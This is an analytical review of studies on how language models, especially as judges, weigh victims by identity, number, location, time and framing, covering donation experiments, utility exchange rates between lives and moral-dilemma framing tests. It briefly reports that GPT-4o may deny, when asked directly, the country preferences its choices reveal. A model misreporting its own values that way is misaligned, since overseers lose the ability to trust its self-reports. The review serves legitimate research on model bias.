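Raiyan tested Meta's LLaMA 3 70B both as a base model, which has had only pretraining, and as an instruction-tuned model, which has had further training to act as an assistant. The identifiable victim effect was larger in the instruction-tuned model (d = 1.38) than in the base model (d = 0.47). Raiyan takes this as support for the hypothesis that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is often part of that further training, amplifies the effect.

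The gap in dollars changed much less than d did. At temperature 0.7, where both versions have results, the base model gave $3.00 to an identified child and $2.25 in response to the statistics, a gap of 75 cents. The instruction-tuned model gave $5.00 and $4.20, a gap of 80 cents. The base model's answers were more than two and a half times as spread out, which lowers its d, so most of the increase in d comes from more uniform answers rather than a larger preference for the child. The clearest change after tuning is that the model gave about $2 more in both cases. Its preference for the child might still have grown by more than 5 cents, because it could not give an identified child more than $5.

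The smaller LLaMA 3 8B provides no useful second comparison. Its instruction-tuned version gave $5 every time. Its base version often failed to answer in the required format, leaving 18 usable answers. The preprint also reports d for the base version as −0.70 in one table and 0.34 in another.

Even a clear difference between the two 70B models would not show which part of the training caused it. Instruction tuning typically combines example conversations, preference labels and safety training, and teaches a model to follow a response format. Raiyan acknowledges that the comparison is only quasi-experimental and that several training differences could contribute. To isolate the effect of preference labels, a researcher would need to train copies of one model that differ only in those labels.

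Comparisons between models from different families don't settle the matter either. Raiyan contrasts heavily instruction-tuned models, which favored the identified child, with reasoning models, which did not. (A reasoning model is trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers.) But GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI also released as a reasoning model, has the second-largest effect in the study. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B has a d of −0.19. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 also had extensive training as assistants, yet both gave more in response to the statistics overall.

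The base model favored the identified child before Meta had trained it to be an assistant. This suggests that pretraining is one source of the preference, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one base model and only a few versions of each text.

### More victims and the same $5

Experiment 7 varied the number of victims from one to three million. Average donations fell from $3.29 for a single child to $2.38 for three million children, or by about 14 cents for each tenfold increase. Adding a comparison to the prompt, such as a football stadium that 100,000 children would fill, modestly raised donations for the two largest groups but did not remove the decline.

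The decline in donations is what psychologists call compassion fade. Raiyan describes it as psychophysical numbing, but in the strict sense that means concern still rises with the number of victims, only more slowly. Compassion fade is better supported in human studies than the singularity effect. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis of 41 studies with 13,259 participants, found that larger groups of victims received less help.

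Part of the decline may come from identifying the single victim rather than from increasing the number of victims. The single victim in Raiyan's example was "a child named Amara, aged 6", while the larger groups were anonymous. A cleaner test would have started with one unnamed child.

Across all the models, the number of victims explained 6 percent of the variation in donations. It explained 33 percent for LLaMA 3 70B but essentially none for Qwen3 235B or IBM's Granite 3.3 8B. Granite gave nearly everyone the full $5 in Experiment 1, so the limit may also explain why its donations barely changed with the number of victims.

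It is also unclear what a sensible donor would do in this experiment. Raiyan argues that donations should rise in proportion to the number of victims, or at least rise steadily. But if $5 buys ten meals, it does so whether 100 children are hungry or three million are, so the larger number is not a clear reason to give more. The models also could not have given in proportion, because one that donated $3.29 for a single child had only $1.71 left to add for the other 2,999,999.

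A judge's task differs from a donor's. When the warehouse's diesel exhaust reaches ten times as many neighbors, it does ten times as much harm, and the answer that recommends the generators should lose more points. In the formula for an evaluator's score, the harm c · N^r grows with N, but the benefit of a fixed donation does not, so Experiment 7 cannot estimate r. An experiment could estimate r if it let the model choose between programs that save different numbers of people.

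The same difficulty affects Experiment 8, which compared one sick child with eight. When the prompt gave no personal details, the models gave $3.33 for one child and $3.13 for eight. With names, ages and short biographies, they gave $3.59 in both cases. Identification therefore raised donations slightly more for the group than for the single child, the reverse of Kogut and Ritov's singularity effect. The results also differ from the failed replication by Majumder and colleagues, in which identification made almost no difference to people's offers.

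The two equal donations of $3.59, which Raiyan calls "perfect quantity neglect", are reasonable if $5 buys the same amount of treatment in either case. Giving 20 cents less to eight children without personal details is harder to defend, since the larger group needed at least as much help.

Experiment 8 also tested whether the models' reported feelings could explain their donations. Raiyan estimates that ratings of distress, such as feeling worried or upset, accounted for 27 percent of the effect of identification, and that ratings of empathic concern accounted for 6 percent. But the required format put the donation before the ratings. Unless a model had already worked out its ratings in a hidden chain of thought, it came up with them after deciding how much to give, and they may be justifications for that amount.

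In Experiment 1, too, the link between feelings and donations differed from the human pattern. Small and colleagues found the strongest correlation among people who saw the identified girl, but in the models the correlation was weaker for identified children (.35) than for statistics (.59). The $5 limit could have weakened the correlation for identified children by making many of those donations identical.

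### Detail and distance

In Experiment 9, more detail about a child did not always bring larger donations, though it should have if naming a victim simply attracted concern. The experiment added one kind of detail at a time. Donations rose by 38 cents when the prompt gave the child's age, then fell as it added her gender, name and home city, reaching a low of $3.27. A full story about the child brought them back up to $3.62.

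Raiyan suggests that a few demographic facts make a person seem more like a data point, an effect the preprint calls "demographic detail fatigue". Simpler explanations are possible. The method section gives the barest description as "a person in need", though an appendix gives it as "a child". If the method section is right, stating an age of seven may have mattered because it revealed that the victim was a child. Adding the name Rokia and the city of Bamako also placed her in Mali, and a model might respond less to a child far from the presumed donor. The experiment changed these features together, so it cannot separate their effects.

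Experiment 10 tested distance more directly. The identified child was Emily from Appalachia in the United States, Katya from Moldova or Rokia from Mali, and the statistics described sick and poor children in the same regions. Models gave an average of $4.08 to Emily and $3.80 to Rokia. When shown statistics instead, they gave $2.88 for Appalachia and $2.80 for Mali. Distance therefore reduced donations by 28 cents for an identified child but by only 8 cents for statistical victims.

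In Raiyan's experiment the identified child lost the most from distance, but Kogut and colleagues found the reverse in people. In their third study, each of 214 Israeli students received 10 one-shekel coins and could give money to a sick student. When the sick student was unidentified, average gifts fell from 8.18 shekels for someone in the participant's own department to 5.78 for someone described only as being from the same country. When the description included the student's initials, the corresponding averages were 7.88 and 8.60.

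The two experiments measure different kinds of distance. Kogut and colleagues kept every victim within the participants' own country, whereas Raiyan's victims differed in nationality and culture. Raiyan cites a 2007 study of this second kind of distance, in which Kogut and Ritov found that a single identified victim had a special effect only when the victim belonged to the participants' own group. The models' result is closer to that finding, though the models still strongly favored the identified child at every distance.

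It is also unclear what counts as near for a language model. The experiment used Appalachia as the near location, which assumes an American donor, but the prompt never gave the donor's nationality. The only hints were the English text and the dollar amounts.

The descriptions also differed in more than location. Emily weighed 35 pounds and Rokia weighed 28, so Rokia appeared to be in greater need, which may have hidden some of the effect of distance. The statistics were 50,000 seriously ill children in Appalachia and more than 500,000 in Mali and its neighbors. Because the number and the location changed together, the results cannot show how much weight a model gives to either one for unidentified victims.

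GPT-OSS-20B contributed a large share of the effect of distance, giving $4.53 to the near victim and $2.76 to the far one. If the 16 models were weighted equally, this difference alone would account for about 11 of the 28 cents. LLaMA 3 Instruct gave $5 wherever the child lived.

The gap between identified and statistical victims was far larger in Experiment 10 than in Experiment 1, with d between 0.99 and 1.26. This is probably partly because the prompt asked for help with "the medical treatment described below". The stories described a child whose life was in danger and who was already in a hospital or clinic, but the statistics described no particular treatment and no immediate danger of death. A donor with no bias toward identified victims could still prefer the urgent case.

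### Models that already know the experiment

Rokia comes from the original human experiment, and textbooks, news articles and charity guides have often retold her story. The models' training data probably includes accounts of the study and its result. When Raiyan asked the models about the identifiable victim effect by name, 94.5 percent described it correctly. This shows that most of them had learned the finding they might be reproducing. It doesn't prove that they recognized the experiment during the donation task, because the question supplied the term.

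This knowledge could push the results in either direction. A model might give more to Rokia because it associates her story with larger donations. It might also recognize the test of bias and give the same amount to everyone, or more to the statistical victims, to avoid the expected mistake. Neither response would reveal much about how the model treats unfamiliar victims, such as the neighbors of a cold-storage warehouse.

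The instructions make imitation more likely. Experiments 2 through 10 told the model that it was a participant in a behavioral economics study and should answer "as a person would". A model that follows this instruction well would predict a typical person's donation. If its prediction reflects the published finding, it should give more to Rokia, even if it would treat all victims alike without that instruction. Experiment 1 also included prompts that assigned no role and prompts that made the model an adviser, but the pooled result combines all of them. A prompt for an LLM judge would not normally ask it to behave like a study participant.

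Every prompt in Experiment 3 described the bias. One version explained that people react more strongly to specific individuals, and another that they react less strongly to statistics. Small and colleagues wrote these two wordings to test whether the word "more" suggested to people that they were giving too much to identified victims. Raiyan's third version described the preference as irrational and told the model to be consistent. The effect was similar in all three versions (d = 0.35, 0.30 and 0.27), and chance could easily explain the differences. The third version raised donations overall but left most of the gap in place.

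The models still treated the two kinds of victims unequally when given a description of the bias, even when they were also instructed to avoid it. Every group in Experiment 3 received such a description, so the experiment cannot show whether the descriptions reduced the effect.

Researchers faced the same problem with older models. In *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023) gave GPT-3 text versions of several human experiments. The model showed some human effects, including priming, in which an earlier word influences a later response. It did not show anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate toward it. Shaki and colleagues could only speculate about whether the model had imitated the human effects or developed them independently. Anchoring is one of the most widely discussed effects in psychology, so its absence suggests that reading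 about a bias does not always make a model reproduce it. But GPT-3 is far less capable than the models in Raiyan's study and may have been worse at recognizing a famous experiment.

The models still favored identified children when the prompts used Emily and Katya, who do not appear in the original experiment, so the effect is less likely to depend entirely on recognizing Rokia. But their stories follow the same template as hers, and the unequal descriptions of need remain a simpler explanation for the size of the gap. A better test would use an unfamiliar situation and change only whether someone has already chosen the victim.

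### Comparing the models with people

Raiyan describes the models' pooled effect of 0.223 as about twice the human effect for a single victim, given in the preprint as a d of about 0.10. This comparison appears to mix two scales. The meta-analysis of human studies found a correlation of .10 for single identified victims, which is equivalent to a d of about 0.20. On the same scale, the models' effect is close to the human one, and Raiyan describes the two as comparable elsewhere in the preprint.

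The choice of human benchmark matters as much as the conversion. The models' average preference is about the same as people's in the uncorrected meta-analysis, but larger than people's in the recent replications. The models' average is also too uncertain to show whether their preference is weaker or stronger than people's, because 0.13 would be below the uncorrected human figure and 0.37 well above it.

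The models also gave much more than people did. They gave $3.79 in response to the statistics in Experiment 1, while people in the original experiment gave $1.17. The models' gifts were imaginary, so this does not establish that they care more. A model can favor an identified child without being indifferent to other victims. Gemini 3.1 Pro favored the identified child much more than Claude Opus 4.6 did, but it also gave more to the statistical victims. Gemini gave $5.00 to the child and $4.13 to the statistical victims, while Claude gave about $3 to each.

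As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the study or a reply to it. Raiyan's project page lists the preprint as under review and describes the code and data as public. Another researcher could therefore check whether repeated runs really produced identical answers and recalculate the effect for each model using every valid trial.

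## Forced choices: how models weigh the number and location of victims

Raiyan's donation experiments could not show how much weight models give to each additional victim, because $5 buys the same help no matter how many people need it. A choice between two rescues avoids this problem, since the larger rescue does more good. The question also states who would benefit, so a model is unlikely to overlook them. Any neglect should therefore come from the discount for distance, k, or the response to numbers, r.

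### From choices to a scale

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes and asked which "implied state of the world" each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question ten times in each order, because models often choose the same letter in both orders when they have no clear preference. In these cases, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, tended to choose A, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to choose B. Averaging over both orders records such answers as a 50–50 split between the two outcomes.

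The researchers then converted the choices into a scale with a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random quantity with an average μ and a spread σ. It predicts that

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. If two averages differ by 0.5 and both spreads are 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome 76 percent of the time. A computer adjusts every μ and σ until the predictions match the observed choices as closely as possible, and μ becomes the outcome's utility.

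In the NeurIPS version of Mazeika and colleagues' paper, GPT-4o's utilities correctly predicted 92.0 percent of its preferences on pairs left out of the fitting, while the same procedure reached 50.3 percent on random answers. But the test covered 500 very different outcomes, from receiving a coffee mug to an asteroid strike. The utilities could predict most of those comparisons correctly and still be imprecise about how GPT-4o weighs lives in one country against lives in another.

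### Exchange rates between lives

To compare countries, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of lives, N, and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b.

Here ln is the natural logarithm, a measures how quickly utility rises with the number of lives, and b raises or lowers the whole curve. The exchange rate between two countries is the ratio of the numbers of lives at which their curves have equal utility.

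As an invented example, suppose a = 0.5 for two countries, while b = 1.0 for Country A and 0.2 for Country B. Saving 100 people in Country A has a utility of 0.5 × 4.61 + 1.0, or about 3.3. Saving about 495 people in Country B has the same utility, so the model treats one life in Country A as worth about five in Country B.

With this method, Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued lives in the United States less than lives in China, and lives in China less than lives in Pakistan. They add that the same model may deny these preferences when asked directly.

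A high exchange rate does not necessarily mean that a model cares far more about one country, because the rate also depends on how strongly the model responds to numbers. If a model barely responds to them, it takes a huge number of extra lives to offset even a slight preference for one country. In the invented example, lowering a from 0.5 to 0.25 with the same difference in b would raise the exchange rate to about 25. The same is true of the evaluator's formula, in which harm counts as k · c · N^r. An exchange rate of ten then implies a tenfold difference in k if r = 1, but only a 3.2-fold difference if r = 0.5 and a 2.1-fold difference if r = 0.32.

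Another difficulty is that the question describes states of the world without stating that the people in the other option will die, so a model might compare two pieces of good news instead of deciding whom to rescue. It might also treat patients in a poorer country as less likely to get help elsewhere. This could explain why Pakistan ranked above the United States, but not why Japan did.

### Does the logarithm show numbing?

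On a logarithmic curve, going from 10 to 20 lives saved adds a · ln 2 to utility, and so does going from 10,000 to 20,000. With a = 0.5, each step adds about 0.35, although the larger step saves 1,000 times as many additional people. The logarithmic curve flattens faster than the square-root curve used earlier to illustrate psychophysical numbing, on which the larger step would add about 32 times as much utility as the smaller one.

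These results don't show that GPT-4o cares this little about additional lives. The researchers chose to fit a logarithm, so the fitted curve was certain to be concave if utility rose with N at all. They report that the curve often fits very well, but the close fit they show as an example concerns different amounts of well-being for particular individuals, not lives in different countries. They also dropped any country or group whose average squared error exceeded 0.05, so the published exchange rates come only from cases that the logarithm fits.

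Even a perfect fit would not establish numbing. Imagine an evaluator that values every life equally but misjudges each total by a random percentage. It would confuse 10,000 with 11,000 about as often as 10 with 11. Its perceived total is N · e^ε, where ε is a random error with spread s, and it picks whichever total seems larger. Taking logarithms of both totals gives

P(N₁ preferred to N₂) = Φ((ln N₁ − ln N₂) / (s√2)),

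which is exactly what a Thurstonian model with logarithmic utility predicts. An evaluator with r = 1 would therefore produce the same curve as one that is numb to large numbers. The logarithm may describe how easily a model tells two totals apart instead of how much it values the lives in them.

Exchange rates do not have this weakness, because stretching or compressing the scale keeps equal utilities equal. It also keeps outcomes in the same order. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) uses that order for a simpler check, correlating the number of people saved in a country with the rank of the fitted utility. A high correlation would rule out complete scope neglect, but it could not determine r, since any r above zero ranks larger rescues higher.

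Gambles would provide better evidence about r. Suppose a model can either save some number of people for certain or take a gamble with equal chances of saving 10 or 1,000. With logarithmic utility, the gamble is worth as much as saving 100 people for certain. With r = 0.5 it is worth about 302, and with r = 1 it is worth 505, the average number saved. A dislike of risk could also lower the model's answer, so the test would need to check for that separately.

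Mazeika and colleagues tested gambles and found that in more capable models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible results. This suggests that the utilities reflect the strength of a model's preferences as well as their order. However, their example is an even chance of winning $100 or nothing, and measuring numbing would require a similar test with numbers of lives.

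### Later models and other contexts

Evidence that the country preferences persist in later models is thin. Pirate Wires republished an analysis by a researcher who writes as Arctotherium, which estimated that GPT-4o values one Nigerian life as much as roughly 20 American lives. Aigazine reports that Arctotherium also applied the method to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that it valued Nigerian lives at 10.8 times British lives, and German lives at 0.4 times British lives. The second result comes from a secondhand account of an informal rerun, so its numbers are best treated as unconfirmed.

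The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* applies a similar method to newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Its questions about countries cover whose growing influence the model would welcome and which country it trusts to be a force for good, but they do not mention lives. A model could rate a country's government as untrustworthy and still give full weight to its citizens' lives.

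*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of whether such preferences stay the same when the task changes. Five models chose between every pair of 50 outcomes, 14 of which involved preventing one death or adding one year of life in one of seven world regions. The models made each choice in a neutral context and while planning a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video-blog script. They could reason briefly before choosing.

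The broad order of outcomes hardly changed between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 between rankings, but 60.8 percent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The researchers also calculated the ratio between the utilities of pairs of outcomes, measured from a zero point of "no change". For the median pair, the largest ratio across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest.

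| Model | Outcomes that changed rank | Lowest correlation between contexts, human-life outcomes | Median change in utility ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 0.68 | 1.69× |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60% | 0.59 | 2.15× |
| Qwen3 30B | 70% | 0.42 | 2.33× |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 0.87 | 2.49× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 0.96 | 3.68× |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked the human-life outcomes in almost the same order in every context, yet its utility ratios changed the most. Its ranking of human lives against other outcomes also depended on context. In the school essay, it ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death for six of the seven regions. It did the same for two regions in the video-blog script and for none in the other contexts.

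The 2.47 figure needs some care because random error alone would make the largest of five measurements exceed the smallest. It is also a ratio of utilities, whereas the rate of ten American lives for one Japanese life is a ratio of numbers of people, which can change much more. In the invented example, doubling the gap between the two values of b from 0.8 to 1.6 would raise the exchange rate from about 5 to 25.

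Mazeika and colleagues had reported that utilities were stable when they translated the question, reworded it, changed the option labels or placed it after long software logs. This is compatible with the findings of Trhlik and colleagues, because none of those changes put the choice inside a new task, and a high correlation across hundreds of outcomes can hide large changes among similar ones. In a separate experiment on rankings of countries, Trhlik and colleagues found some support for the distinction between changing the task and changing the wording. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context produced significant differences in 37 percent of comparisons, compared with 10 percent for paraphrasing and 5 percent for changing the temperature.

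Grading an answer is another context, and neither study tested it, so GPT-4o's exchange rates provide little basis for predicting how it would grade an answer that harms people in Pakistan or the United States. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* also reports a gap between models' fitted utilities and their behavior. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option somewhat more than 60 percent of the time.

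### The same numbers in text and in pictures

*Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, March 2026) measured how six models that accept both text and images respond to numbers, without fitting a utility curve. The experiment used nine dilemmas in which acting would save some people and sacrifice others. It varied the ratio of lives saved to lives sacrificed in seven steps from 1:10 to 10:1, while keeping details such as the people's race fixed.

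Each dilemma appeared in three modes. In text mode, the model read a short description. In image mode, it saw a picture in the style of a sandbox video game, with the description printed inside it. In caption mode, the model first described the picture and copied out its text, then decided from those words alone. If decisions differed between text and caption modes, the extra detail in the captions would be a likely cause. A further difference between caption and image modes would suggest that the picture itself had an effect.

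With text or captions, most models acted more often as the number of people saved rose relative to the number sacrificed, usually along an S-shaped curve. With images, this ratio often had less effect. In the text condition, Llama 3.2 90B's probability of acting rose from about 0.1 when one person would be saved and ten sacrificed to 0.6 when the numbers were reversed, but with images it stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 at every ratio. Qwen3-VL-8B's responses to images were largely the same whether acting would save one person or five.

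Failure to read the numbers is unlikely to explain this. When asked to copy the text from the images, all six models reproduced it with more than 95 percent similarity. The researchers suggest that pictures trigger a quick, intuitive response, as in some theories of human thinking, or that developers' safety training covers text better than images. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. It is also possible that a model can copy a number when asked but gives it less attention when a picture surrounds it.

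Not every model showed the effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash responded to numbers more consistently across the three modes, and Qwen3-VL-32B was more consistent than the 8B version. Gemini often refused to answer in text and caption modes but almost never in image mode, so its results across modes may come from different sets of dilemmas.

LLaVA-v1.6-34B changed the most, but its result is weaker evidence of lost sensitivity to numbers than it appears. It acted about 10 percent of the time in text mode and nearly always in image mode, whatever the ratio. Because it rarely acted in text mode, it had little sensitivity to lose, and the change was mainly in its willingness to act.

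In a second test, Yang and colleagues varied the number of people in a trolley problem, along with their race, gender and profession, and estimated how much each factor contributed to the decisions. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the contribution of numbers fell from about 22 percent with captions to under 5 percent with images, while that of personal characteristics rose from 58 to 95 percent. These percentages are shares of a total, so the share for personal characteristics could have risen only because the other influences shrank.

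The ratios also covered a narrow range. The experiment can show whether a model distinguishes 1:10 from 10:1, but not whether it distinguishes 4 victims from 400 or 10,000 from 20,000. Choices that stay the same when the numbers change are not always evidence of neglect, because a model might follow a rule against sacrificing anyone.

### Why stating both numbers helps

A number is easier to use when there is another to compare it with. A model given only the information that an answer will cause 400 hospital stays must rate how much 400 matters on a scale from 1 to 10, and it may give the same score to 4 or 4,000. If the model is given two answers, one that will cause 400 stays and one that will cause 4, it only has to identify the smaller number. Trhlik and colleagues make the related point that models struggle to use rating scales consistently, while a direct comparison requires no shared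 standard.

Forced choices can exaggerate a model's sensitivity to the number of victims. When two options differ only in number, a model can pick the one that saves more people without giving any particular weight to the additional lives. Choices that set the number of victims against a benefit to the user measure this sensitivity better.

The answers a judge reads may not state the number of victims. Neither warehouse answer, for example, mentions the neighbors. A model that does well on forced choices can respond to the number of victims when the question supplies it, but it may not do so when it has to estimate the number itself.

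### Whose distance?

A language model has no home from which to measure distance. It might treat its developer's country as near, or reflect the viewpoint of the people who wrote most of its training text. It might also infer where the user lives and treat people there as near, or give each country a fixed weight unrelated to distance.

The evidence does not show that models simply favor their developer's country. GPT-4o, made by an American company, ranked American lives below lives in Japan, China and Pakistan. Models in Raiyan's donation experiment showed the opposite tendency, giving slightly more to a child in Appalachia than to one in Mali, but Raiyan had told them to answer as a person would.

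Trhlik and colleagues asked models about 15 countries, with questions such as which had better "vibes" or a more interesting culture. On these questions, models from France (Mistral), China (Qwen) and the United States (Claude) all leaned toward the Global South. Compared with its own average across contexts, every model shifted toward the Global North in the neutral context and toward the Global South when writing a video-blog script. Liking a country's culture differs from valuing its citizens' lives, but these shifts suggest that models don't judge countries from one fixed viewpoint. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the models' preferences changed or the models inferred what different audiences would expect.

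The user's location matters most when an answer would harm third parties, because a judge that adopts the user's viewpoint would discount harm far from the user. Mazeika and colleagues' question doesn't say where the user is, so it cannot test this. Suppose the user owns the warehouse, and one answer would send its toxic waste to a dump beside 40,000 people. A researcher could place the owner in Ohio or Lahore and the dump in either place, making four cases. If the judge penalizes the answer more whenever the owner and the dump are in the same place, it is discounting harm by distance from the user. If it penalizes the answer more when the dump is in one particular place, wherever the owner is, it is giving the two places fixed weights.

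### Victims in the future

Harm can also be distant in time. The warehouse's waste might not poison people until 50 years from now, and a judge could discount those victims even if it treated people in every country equally.

Mazeika and colleagues tested how models respond to delay, but only with money. They had models choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months, then found the delayed amount that each model treated as equal to the $1,000. GPT-4o's answers closely followed a hyperbolic curve, in which value falls quickly over the first months and more slowly afterwards. Humans also tend to discount the future this way. The researchers took this as a sign that larger models place considerable weight on the distant future.

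That conclusion does not extend to future victims. Someone can invest $1,000 today and have more in five years, which is a good reason to prefer it now, but nobody can invest a life saved today. Choices about delayed money also involve patience about one's own reward, whereas the harm to future victims falls on other people. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, which is common for money, a death in 50 years would count for less than a tenth as much as a death today.

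A direct test would ask a model to choose between saving 100 people this year and saving a larger number in 50 years. The prompt would have to state that both rescues are certain, because otherwise a model might reasonably prefer the earlier one, since plans for the distant future often fail. The researcher could then raise the number of future lives until the choice changed. A model that weighs present and future lives equally would switch as soon as that number passed 100.

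## Framing, vividness and inaction in moral dilemmas: models compared with people

The forced choices varied how many people were in danger and where they lived. Other experiments kept the danger roughly constant and changed the text around it. They spelled out a consequence, described suffering vividly, or made the same harm result from action instead of inaction. When wording alone changes an answer, psychologists call this a framing effect. Several experiments also tested people, so they can show whether models and people react to the same things.

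### Why a general bias score is not enough

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, ran 30,000 tests for 30 biases on 20 models and confirmed earlier findings that models have such biases. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025), another broad assessment, attributes such biases to human-written training text. LLM judges are therefore unlikely to be immune to framing.

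However, a general bias score reveals little about a judge's concern for outsiders. Two judges could have the same average over 30 biases even if one is swayed by irrelevant numbers and the other overlooks the warehouse's neighbors. A judge could even do well on a framing test because it gives the neighbors no weight, so no description of them can change its verdict. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) make a broader version of this point in the title of their article, *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*.

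### Consequences, suffering and relatives

Sauter and Schirmer (2026) ran a more relevant experiment in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*. They selected 302 short dilemmas from MoralChoice, a 2023 collection. In each, exactly one of the two possible actions breaks a moral rule, such as "do not kill." In one dilemma, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader.

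Sauter and Schirmer had GPT-4o write up to three variations of each dilemma and checked them by hand. In the hostage case, the first variation adds that killing the leader could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes. The second adds the hostages' terrified screams, heard on a recording. In the third, the hostages are "your family." The two possible actions are the same in every variation. The final set had 269 variations that stated consequences, 138 that described suffering and 178 that made the victim a relative or someone else close.

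Each of the 22 models answered every version 60 times, across three question formats and both orders of the options. The main measure is the contextual preference shift:

shift = P(breaking the rule | variation) − P(breaking the rule | original dilemma).

If a model chooses to kill the leader in 12 of 60 answers to the original and 18 of 60 answers to the version with screams, the shift is 0.10, or 10 percentage points.

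In the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models usually followed the rule. Each of the three kinds of added text made nearly every model more willing to break it, typically by 5 to 15 points. On average across models, stated consequences had the largest effect, followed by vivid suffering and then relationship. Exceptions included Claude Sonnet 4.5, which responded most strongly to emotional and relational changes.

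Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, showing each person only one version of each dilemma. People's willingness to break the rule rose by 0.122 when the victim was someone close, by 0.105 when the text described suffering and by 0.083 when it stated consequences. Ranked by size, these effects were in the reverse of the models' average order.

The survey shows that people respond to all three changes, but it is too small to establish how the changes rank. If about a quarter of the participants saw each version, the difference of 0.039 between relationship and consequences is about 1.4 times its standard error, so chance could explain it. The models' ranking is based on the full set of dilemmas, but the people's is based on 20 dilemmas about four of the ten moral rules. Most participants were under 35, and 86 percent had a European background.

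A model that agreed with people on the original dilemmas did not necessarily react as they did to the added text. GPT-4o mini put 65 percent of the originals in the same category as people did (rule-breaking, ambiguous or rule-following), and its shifts in response to the added text had correlations of 0.28 to 0.50 with theirs. OpenHermes 2.5, a small open model, agreed on only 35 percent of the originals, but its correlations were 0.52 for consequences and 0.61 for suffering. With only 20 dilemmas, a correlation must exceed about 0.45 to be unlikely to have arisen by chance. Of the 18 correlations Sauter and Schirmer list for the best-aligned model from each of six providers, only three are that high.

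The three variations also differ in how clearly they show a bias. In the hostage dilemma, the clause about consequences adds that killing the leader would prevent further crimes, so becoming more willing to kill him may be a sensible response to new information. Many ethicists also think it is acceptable to favor one's own family to some degree. The screams are the best test of framing, because the hostages are in the same danger whether or not anyone hears them.

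### Stated costs and inferred costs

These results are fairly encouraging for cases where an answer states the harm to third parties. If the diesel answer mentioned that the exhaust would cause four hospital stays a year, most models would probably give that sentence some weight even without a description of a particular patient. On average, they responded more to plain consequences than to vivid suffering, the opposite of what a strong identifiable victim effect would suggest.

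The stated consequence plays a different role in the two tasks, though. In the dilemmas, it is a reason to break a moral rule to help people in danger. In the warehouse case, it is a reason to disappoint the user, whom the judge's instructions may tell it to serve. Sauter and Schirmer's models did not have to please a user or grade answers.

A shift of 10 percentage points would also leave many verdicts unchanged. Suppose a judge picks the battery answer in 15 percent of readings, and a sentence about the hospital stays raises this to 25 percent. The judge still picks the diesel answer in the other 75 percent, so if the developer records only the more common verdict, the label does not change.

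The experiment, like the forced choices, provides much less evidence about costs that a judge has to infer. Even the original version of the hostage dilemma mentions the hostages and their danger, so q, the chance that the judge notices a harm, should already be close to 1.

The original hostage dilemma already implies that the hostages could die, so a model that had fully taken this into account should have changed its judgment little when another clause made the risk explicit. The observed shift could mean that models underuse what a text implies, or that they responded to the new benefit of preventing further crimes. Testing a clause that states only the risk to the hostages would separate these explanations.

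A judge's ordinary strictness won't reveal how it will react to such a clause. Across the 22 models, those that almost always followed the rules shifted about as much as those that often broke them. Newer proprietary models were less sensitive to the added text than their predecessors, while newer open models were more sensitive. (Sauter and Schirmer could also raise or lower the sensitivity of one small model by altering its internal activations.)

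### Emotional text that has nothing to do with the victim

A model that breaks a rule after reading about screams may be responding to the hostages' suffering or only to the unpleasant language. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested the second possibility in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* They collected 30 short texts and 30 images that were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant but had no bearing on the moral question. One pleasant text described a picnic, and an unpleasant one described a foul smell. The researchers left out extreme events, such as a death in the family, because those could excuse someone from ordinary duties.

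For MoralChoice dilemmas, the researchers put the irrelevant text first and then began the dilemma with the word "Later." Unpleasant text generally made the four models less likely to follow moral rules. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, changed the most. In easy cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, its probability of following the rule fell by more than 30 percentage points on average. But pleasant and neutral text also lowered its probability, so much of the drop came from adding any text at all. Compared with neutral text, unpleasant text lowered the models' probabilities by a little over 10 points at most.

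In two further tests, the models evaluated other people's behavior, which is closer to what an LLM judge does. In one, they rated 500 everyday actions as good, acceptable or wrong. Adding unpleasant text to the system prompt (a model's standing instructions) raised Qwen3 4B's probability of answering "wrong" by more than 20 points compared with no added text, and more than 15 compared with neutral text. GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, showed no reliable change.

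The other test used 250 posts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly, and the effects were smaller and less consistent. The largest was in Gemma 3 4B, which became 7.1 points more likely to conclude that everyone involved had behaved badly, or 4.5 points more than with neutral text. Length may partly explain the difference. The irrelevant texts averaged 941 characters, far longer than the 57-character descriptions of everyday actions but less than half as long as the Reddit posts.

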